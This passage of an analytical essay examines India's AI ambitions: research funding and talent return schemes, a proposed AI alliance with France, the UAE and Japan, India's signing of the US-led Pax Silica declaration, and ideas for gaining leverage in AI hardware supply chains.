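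Pai writes that students leaving India is not entirely a bad thing, though he regrets that they spend $10 billion a year abroad. He is more concerned about poor students who have to stay in bad colleges. Anirudh Suri's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts more weight on top researchers, whom he wants India to attract and keep so that it can compete. Suri sees data, capital, talent and advanced research concentrating in a few firms and even fewer countries. If he is right, producing more ordinary graduates will not be enough.

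### Can India bring its researchers home?

When Donald Trump raised the fee for new H-1B visas, which many Indian technology workers use, to $100,000 in 2025, some Indian commentators predicted that large numbers of these workers would return, and hoped this would solve India's talent shortage. Datta (2025), in *Visa Shock Stalls India's Talent Race*, called this wishful thinking and argued that India would first have to put much more emphasis on research. Gateway House, an Indian foreign policy think tank, reported that Germany and Canada had moved quickly to attract these workers and that China was offering a new visa, while the Indian government had been slow to respond.

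India's earlier attempts to attract scientists did poorly. According to Gateway House, India's 2017 Vajra scheme offered scientists abroad a generous $10,000 to $15,000 a month but drew just over 100 scholars and produced six patents. Patents are a crude measure of research, but the number of scholars is clearly small. Times Higher Education's *Modi's latest brain regain scheme arrives at an auspicious moment* reports that the government's own think tank, NITI Aayog, blamed "limited flexibility" and "procedural bottlenecks" for the weak results of such schemes. This is good evidence for the argument from state capacity, because the money was available and poor administration still weakened the results.

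The newest attempt is the Prime Minister Research Chair scheme, which opened for applications on 1 June 2026 and aims to attract at least 120 researchers and technologists of Indian origin. Times Higher Education says it has a good chance of doing better than earlier schemes. Even if it fills every place, presumably only some will go to AI researchers. A few dozen good scientists could still matter if each builds a laboratory and trains PhD students, but that depends on whether their universities let them hire people and buy equipment without long delays.

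### Must the state pay for risky research?

Pai's critics can reply that India has no one but the state to pay for research. A column in Advisor Perspectives (February 2025) argued that the state must step in because Indian companies are too averse to risk to back research with uncertain returns. The Bloomberg columnist Andy Mukherjee (2025) wanted massive government support for research universities so that India would own basic AI technologies instead of permanently importing them. iSPIRT asked for publicly funded research before the product stage, along with industrial policy and startups built on advanced science. It conceded that India's software industry had grown without such help but did not expect AI to do the same.

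The figures support the complaint about companies. According to *A Pathway to AI Governance*, India spends 0.64 per cent of GDP on research and development, with only about 37 per cent of that coming from the private sector. China spends 2.4 per cent. If the rest of India's spending is public and the government doubled it, the total would rise to about 1.04 per cent of GDP, still less than half of China's share. Public money can help, but India will not catch up unless its companies also spend more.

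Researchers disagree about why companies spend so little. Pai's colleagues Pradhan and Kotasthane (2024) blame restrictive labour laws and India's limited part in world trade, among other things, and recommend lower corporate taxes, more predictable policy and closer ties between universities and industry. In their view, companies are cautious because business conditions are bad, and improving them would do more than having the state take the companies' place. Sarvam, whose funding is mostly private, is weak evidence for this view. But it had subsidised compute before its 2026 fundraising, so public money may have made it less risky to invest in.

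Pai and his co-authors also want more public money for research, so calls for it are a weaker objection to his position than they first seem. The disagreement is over who should do the research. *Transforming Science and Technology in India*, a chapter of the Government of India's 2017–18 Economic Survey, described India as unique in how much of its research the government itself carries out. In most countries companies do most of the research, even where the state provides much of the money. Pai argues that the state should fund universities and let others run them, and the same approach would suit AI research. India has begun to move this way by offering companies and startups low-cost state finance for research, though officials still have to choose the projects.

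India could also pursue both frontier research and diffusion. Debjani Ghosh works on both. *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026) describes her as the chief architect of NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub and says she co-chaired the Delhi summit's working group on AI for economic growth and social good. The two aims compete less for people than one might expect, because frontier research needs a few exceptional scientists, while diffusion mostly needs engineers, and India has many of those. But they compete for money and the same officials' attention, so anyone who wants both still has to explain how a government short of capable administrators would manage them.

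## Which countries should India build AI with?

Partners could supply some of the money and technology that India lacks. In the January 2026 policy brief, Sharma and colleagues, including Pai, recommend an AI alliance with France, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan that leaves out the United States and China. The central idea comes from an earlier essay that Pai wrote alone, so the brief is better evidence of his own opinion than most of the joint texts. A month after the brief appeared, India joined an American-led group on AI supply chains.

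### Why leave out the United States and China?

The authors write that for close to two decades, India's relations with Washington improved while India balanced China through loose groupings such as the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia. They think this approach no longer works reliably. Under the second Trump administration, the United States has become "volatile and transactional", and it objects to India's purchases of Russian energy. China remains India's rival even when their leaders embrace in public. Russia, India's former alternative, increasingly depends on China. The authors conclude that relying on either the United States or China for critical supply chains now carries "unacceptable sovereignty risks".

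Five months later, Washington cut Indian users off from two of Anthropic's models, which supports the part of this argument about the United States. The part about China is weaker for AI than for other industries. The argument's examples of Chinese leverage include rare earths and the ingredients of medicines, but China cannot take back an open-weight model that has already been downloaded.

The brief proposes twelve sectoral plurilateral blocs, small groups of countries that fear economic coercion by the United States and China and cooperate closely in one sector. The subjects range from electric vehicles to disaster relief. India would begin with pilots in space, AI and digital public infrastructure (shared systems for things like identity and payments). Each bloc would serve as a "geopolitical backstop" if a major power cut off supplies. Meanwhile, India would continue its "westward tilt"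 to get capital, markets and technology, and would deal with China where that brought investment or market access.

The authors doubt that existing forums could do this job. They call the Quad India's most successful recent group but think the United States dominates its agenda. They consider the Global Partnership on AI, an international policy forum, too broad to shield a member from pressure. That judgement is reasonable but a little unfair, because the forum was not set up to supply chips or models.

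### How does a "bubble of trust" grow?

The authors call what would hold a bloc together a "bubble of trust". Members would integrate their economies only in the chosen sector and leave their other disagreements alone. They would build trust by trading and investing more, gaining confidence in one another's courts and regulators, and aligning their policies enough for private firms to work across borders. Once the rules worked, the bloc could admit other countries that accepted them.

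Pai earlier used the phrase for a different group, the four Quad countries, in *A Middle Path to Economic Cooperation*. He wanted them to form a bubble in the information industries so that they could manage their dependence on China. The United States would contribute intellectual property, Japan high-value manufacturing, Australia specialities such as quantum computing, and India skilled people. The brief dates the essay to December 2025, but Pai probably wrote it around 2021, since he hopes in it that a working group announced that March will have a proposal ready for the next Quad summit.

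In the AI bloc, France and the UAE replace the United States and Australia. In his earlier essay, Pai asks Quad governments to allow preferential access to chip design software, while under the brief, India and its partners would develop open alternatives to the American tools.

He has been more consistent in rejecting self-sufficiency. The essay calls the pursuit of technological sovereignty "self-defeating", because no country can match the combined talent of the world. The brief calls for "functional sovereignty", meaning that a bloc can make binding decisions and set standards in its own field, but no member would have to build everything itself. Joshi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the experience of India and the UAE in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*. She thinks complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they don't have to depend on the United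 States or China.

The new membership removes shared values as a source of trust. Pai's essay relied on them as well as on shared interests, and contrasted liberal democracies with authoritarian China. The UAE is not a democracy, and the brief relies more on complementary strengths and a common fear of coercion. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier sees India as the anchor of a democratic alternative to China's model, which fits Pai's older group better than his newer one.

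Bhandari (2026) mentions in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the UAE increasingly works with China on AI. An alliance that shared technology with the UAE would therefore need rules about what members could pass on, and a way to check that they complied.

### The Intelligence for All Alliance

The brief calls the AI bloc the Intelligence for All Alliance and describes it as the start of a third AI ecosystem, alongside the American and Chinese ones. France would contribute research and open-weight models, the UAE would provide capital, Japan would provide advanced chip manufacturing, and India would provide engineers and a large market. Together they would finance shared compute, set open standards for models, and develop open alternatives to Nvidia's CUDA platform and to electronic design automation tools, the software engineers use to design chips.

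The software may be the most useful part of the alliance. Pai and his co-authors had already suggested something similar for India alone in *A Pathway to AI Governance*. Four countries could share the cost, and each could use all of the results. But developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, so the alliance would also have to give them a good reason to switch.

Chips are a harder problem. Japan has an important semiconductor industry but no established rival to Nvidia, and Bhandari notes that India's processing power comes from Nvidia and Google chips. If the alliance filled a shared data centre with American GPUs, the US government could still block further deliveries. The alliance would therefore protect India less at first than its members' complementary strengths suggest.

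Shared compute may also be less urgent for India than the brief implies. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* (October 2026) found that India was building AI compute faster than the country could use it. A joint fund would help India more by paying for a few large training clusters than by adding general capacity.

Pai returned to the subject in February 2026 in *India's Paths To AI Power Will Be Many, Not One*, the lead essay of an India's World issue on the country's AI ambitions. He objects to the "breathless narrative" of AI as an existential, winner-takes-all race, and agrees with another contributor that AI has not changed the fundamental nature of global politics. Happymon Jacob, the magazine's editor, writes in *From the Editor* that Pai sees India's path to AI power in sectoral plurilateralism rather than grand doctrines.

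The alliance's third ecosystem is worth having if Pai is right that several countries can prosper with models somewhat behind the best. If the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system instead gained a permanent advantage over everyone else, four latecomers who pooled their resources would probably still lose. His 2025 column on diffusion said that early adopters could take a lead and keep it, but this is compatible with several countries prospering, because many can adopt a technology early.

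### What would the four countries do first?

Under the proposal, the alliance would begin with a real project, a multilingual large language model that the four countries would train on a shared cloud system. A joint venture would own the model, with each country's share based on what it put in, and the partners would need an agreement on intellectual property. They would offer the model in African and Asian markets where AI that works mainly in English is a barrier, and the income would support the venture after the initial government funding ran out.

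This project belongs to the first of three overlapping phases, in which pilots would show which Indian ministries can work quickly and whether foreign partners mean what they say. In the second phase, India would build on the pilots that worked, end the rest, and add members only to fill gaps in the bloc's abilities. In the third, it would start the remaining blocs and use the successful ones to gain political influence. The authors warn against launching all twelve at once, which is sensible for a government short of skilled administrators.

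A multilingual model is a cheap way to find out whether the four governments can cooperate, but it doesn't show why they need one another, because Sarvam has already trained a model for Indian languages with modest public support. The business plan also conflicts somewhat with the commitment to openness. If the alliance publishes the model's weights, a company in Nairobi or Jakarta can run the model without paying for it. The venture could still charge for hosting and technical help, but so could its competitors.

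For the longer term, the authors' model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951 and whose institutions had real power over production quotas, prices and market access. Each member came to depend on the others, so leaving would have hurt it more than staying, and within ten years their cooperation had prepared the way for a wider economic community. The authors want India's blocs to have institutions with similar authority, so that the AI alliance, for instance, could decide what counts as safe deployment or set rules for moving data across borders without waiting for anyone else's standards.

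The comparison is useful for thinking about institutions but less so for supply. The six European countries mined coal and made steel themselves, so they could pool what they most needed. The AI partners would have to buy their most important input, advanced GPUs, from outside the group. India's contribution is also easy to get without an alliance, since foreign companies already hire Indian engineers and sell to Indian customers. To keep its partners from leaving, India would have to offer them something extra, such as guaranteed government purchases of the joint model.

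### Has India formed such a bloc?

The four countries do not appear to have formed the alliance, although India and the UAE signed a bilateral agreement on AI cooperation before the brief came out. Hindustan Times' *The middle-power question that New Delhi faces today* (2026) describes India as ambivalent about coalitions of middle powers and predicts that its interest will fade quickly if they produce talk but little action. Another supporter of the idea is Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. At a briefing during the Delhi summit, he argued for a middle-power "CERN for AI" that would pool funds and data (Singh, 2026, *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*).

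India has moved faster with the United States. On the last day of the summit it signed Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the United States had launched with other countries in December 2025. Bhandari points out that the text mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once, though many Indian reports treated it as a semiconductor agreement. He sees the declaration as a way to promote American AI technology and limit the spread of China's. In return, it promises trusted partners access to the American "full stack", and Bhandari found no licensing requirements attached.

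The promise did not protect India for long, because the June order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. In March Bhandari had urged the State Department to assure partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. India had little to appeal to, because the declaration is only a political statement. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, cites a Euronews report that the European Commission has confirmed the declaration is not legally binding.

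Even so, in November India joined the United States and eight other countries in a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It had stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warns that staying out could leave India isolated as others write the rules.

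Joining Pax Silica is consistent with the "westward tilt" in the brief, and because the declaration is non-binding, India could still form a bloc as well. Membership and the bloc would conflict later, if the bloc succeeded. The brief's test is whether members would adopt a technical standard that the United States or China opposed. India would find that harder if it also relied on Washington's goodwill for chips. Open replacements for CUDA would also compete directly with the technology that Pax Silica promotes. ThePrint's *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026) argues more generally that India must guard its strategic autonomy inside the group.

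The proposed partners also disagree about Pax Silica. Japan has joined, but France has been one of its loudest critics and has called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to the Euronews report. The European Commission still signed for the EU in June, as EconoTimes reported in *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). France's opposition may make it the easiest of the three to interest in an alternative. Japan would probably want assurances that the alliance was not aimed at Washington.

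### Could India gain leverage within existing supply chains?

Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, has a different answer to dependence. In an April 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he takes up other Carnegie scholars' idea that a country should find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, and build its economic and foreign policy around that bottleneck. If other countries need what India makes, they have a reason not to cut India off.

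He would start by having the government map demand for every kind of AI hardware, from chips and circuit boards to cooling systems and transformers. He sees one opportunity in central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs in data centres. Demand for them has risen as companies run more AI models, and assembling, testing and packaging them is easier than making advanced GPUs. Another opportunity is Apple, whose products already account for $50 billion of exports from India. Bhandari wants India to move from assembling Apple's devices to taking on more of the chip production for them.

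This plan suits India's present abilities better than a race to build GPUs, but the leverage it is meant to give India is still mostly hypothetical. In his March commentary, Bhandari wrote that Indian firms were among the world's top ten suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear for data centres. That is a good business, but a customer who quarrels with India can buy from the others. Apple could also shift production to another country. To have leverage, India would need a product that buyers could not replace for months or years, and Bhandari does not identify one that India already makes.

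He also ties leverage to trade. India's share of the global economy has hardly grown in a decade, which he links to its limited part in international supply chains. He wants India to make imported electronic components cheaper so that its manufacturers can export more, which it can do without waiting for France, the UAE or Japan to agree. Pai would probably approve, given his preference for open markets, and the brief recommends that India make itself indispensable to its partners. The two plans could reinforce each other, because India would have more to offer an alliance if it exported hardware that everyone needs. Both plans would take time, so neither would help much if an Indian bank lost access to a foreign model next month.
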